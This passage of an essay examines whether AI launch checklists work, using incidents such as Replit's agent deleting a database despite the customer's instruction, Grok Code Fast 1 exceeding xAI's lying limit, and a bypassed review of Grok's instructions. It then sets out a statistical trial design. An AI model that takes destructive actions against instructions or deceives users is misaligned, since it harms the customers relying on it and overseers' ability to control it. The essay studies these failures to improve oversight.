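| Grok on X, May 2025 | It brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone bypassed a required review |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | It exceeded its developer's limit on lying | The developer argued that the limit didn't apply |
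| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Google released a much stronger version without publishing a new risk evaluation | Google argued that the existing evaluation applied |

The customer had told Replit's agent not to make changes, but nothing enforced the instruction. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible and that the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases.

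Anthropic explained several faults in Claude in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company's evaluations hadn't detected the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another checklist item would have helped only if it measured something those evaluations didn't.

After the Grok incident in May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review of such changes. Company policy required the review, but the software evidently allowed a change without it.

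The last two cases come from Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the watchdog that also challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. A week after xAI published its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't cover a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a model that acts as an agent. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

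Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the earlier evaluation still applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had also done further safety evaluations. Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after releasing Deep Think, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

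In five of the six cases, the company already had a relevant check or rule. This suggests that companies should spend at least as much effort on enforcing and improving their existing items as on adding new ones. But two of the cases come from the Midas Project, which looks for broken commitments and therefore finds them, and neither case is known to have hurt anyone. The other four cases are one missing item, one optional item, one inadequate check and one bypassed review, which shows only that each of these problems occurs.

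The sorting also depends on how someone describes the failure. The GPT-4o case belongs under "no item" if the relevant item is a test for sycophancy, but under "optional" if it is the hands-on testing that made some staff uneasy.

A larger collection of failures still couldn't show what checklists prevent. Suppose 100 systems have the same defect, and a required test stops 80 of them. The other 20 pass the test and cause incidents. Incident databases include only those 20, because the 80 that were stopped never harmed anyone. An investigator who studies only the incidents will find that every system involved passed the test, and may conclude that the test is useless.

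### What a proper test would need

A company could find out whether an item works by requiring it for some launches and leaving it optional for others, then comparing the incidents. The main difficulty is that it would need a lot of launches. If the share of launches that cause an incident falls from p₁ to p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

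A value of 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Share of launches with an incident | Launches needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Falls from 5% to 2.5% | About 900 |
| Falls from 5% to 3.5% | About 2,800 |
| Falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | About 47,000 |

Even Microsoft, with nearly 2,500 reviews a year, would need more than two years of launches to detect the fall from 5% to 3.5%. No company will ever have enough catastrophes to measure an effect on them, so researchers would have to study something more common, such as near misses or the share of planted defects that the item catches.

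The fairest practical design is a staggered introduction like the one in the Norwegian surgical trial. Suppose a company has 40 product teams and wants to know whether to require a comparison across languages. It randomly assigns the teams to four groups of ten. The comparison is optional for everyone for the first three months, then becomes required for one more group every three months until all teams must do it.

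With 2,500 launches a year, this trial would cover about 3,100 launches in 15 months, half of them under the requirement. That is enough to detect a fall in the incident rate from 5% to 2.5%, but not from 5% to 3.5%. The number of launches needed may be higher, because launches by the same team resemble each other. In a simple trial that kept each team in one group, with 50 launches per team, a correlation of 0.02 between a team's launches would double the number needed. The staggered design offsets some of this increase by comparing each team with its own earlier record, but it needs extra launches to separate the item's effect from changes over time.

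The company should count every launch after a team's starting date, including waived launches and pilots. If it counts only launches that completed the item, careful teams will make the item look better than it is. It also has to define an incident in advance, monitor all teams equally, and have people classify the incidents without knowing which rule applied. Otherwise an item that makes teams more alert to incidents could appear to cause them, as larger teams seemed to in the Infosys survey. Some teams may also rush out a launch just before their starting date, which should be visible in the launch dates.

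A trial like this suits items whose value is in doubt. The retailer shouldn't test its refund cap this way, because it would lose money during the year the cap was optional.

For outsiders to check the result, the company would have to release a record of each launch, with code numbers in place of product names:

- the date, the team, the risk tier and roughly how many people used the system;
- the version of the checklist in force, and whether each item was required, optional or waived;
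- the result of each item and its pass mark at the time;
- whether the company released, changed, delayed or cancelled the system, and for how long any delay lasted;
- any incidents in the next 90 days, with their severity and who discovered them.

The record must include systems that never reached customers, because the checklist may have stopped them for good reason. An independent team could retest a sample of these systems to estimate how many were blocked unnecessarily. If the company considers the record too sensitive to publish, an outside analyst could review it and publish only the totals.
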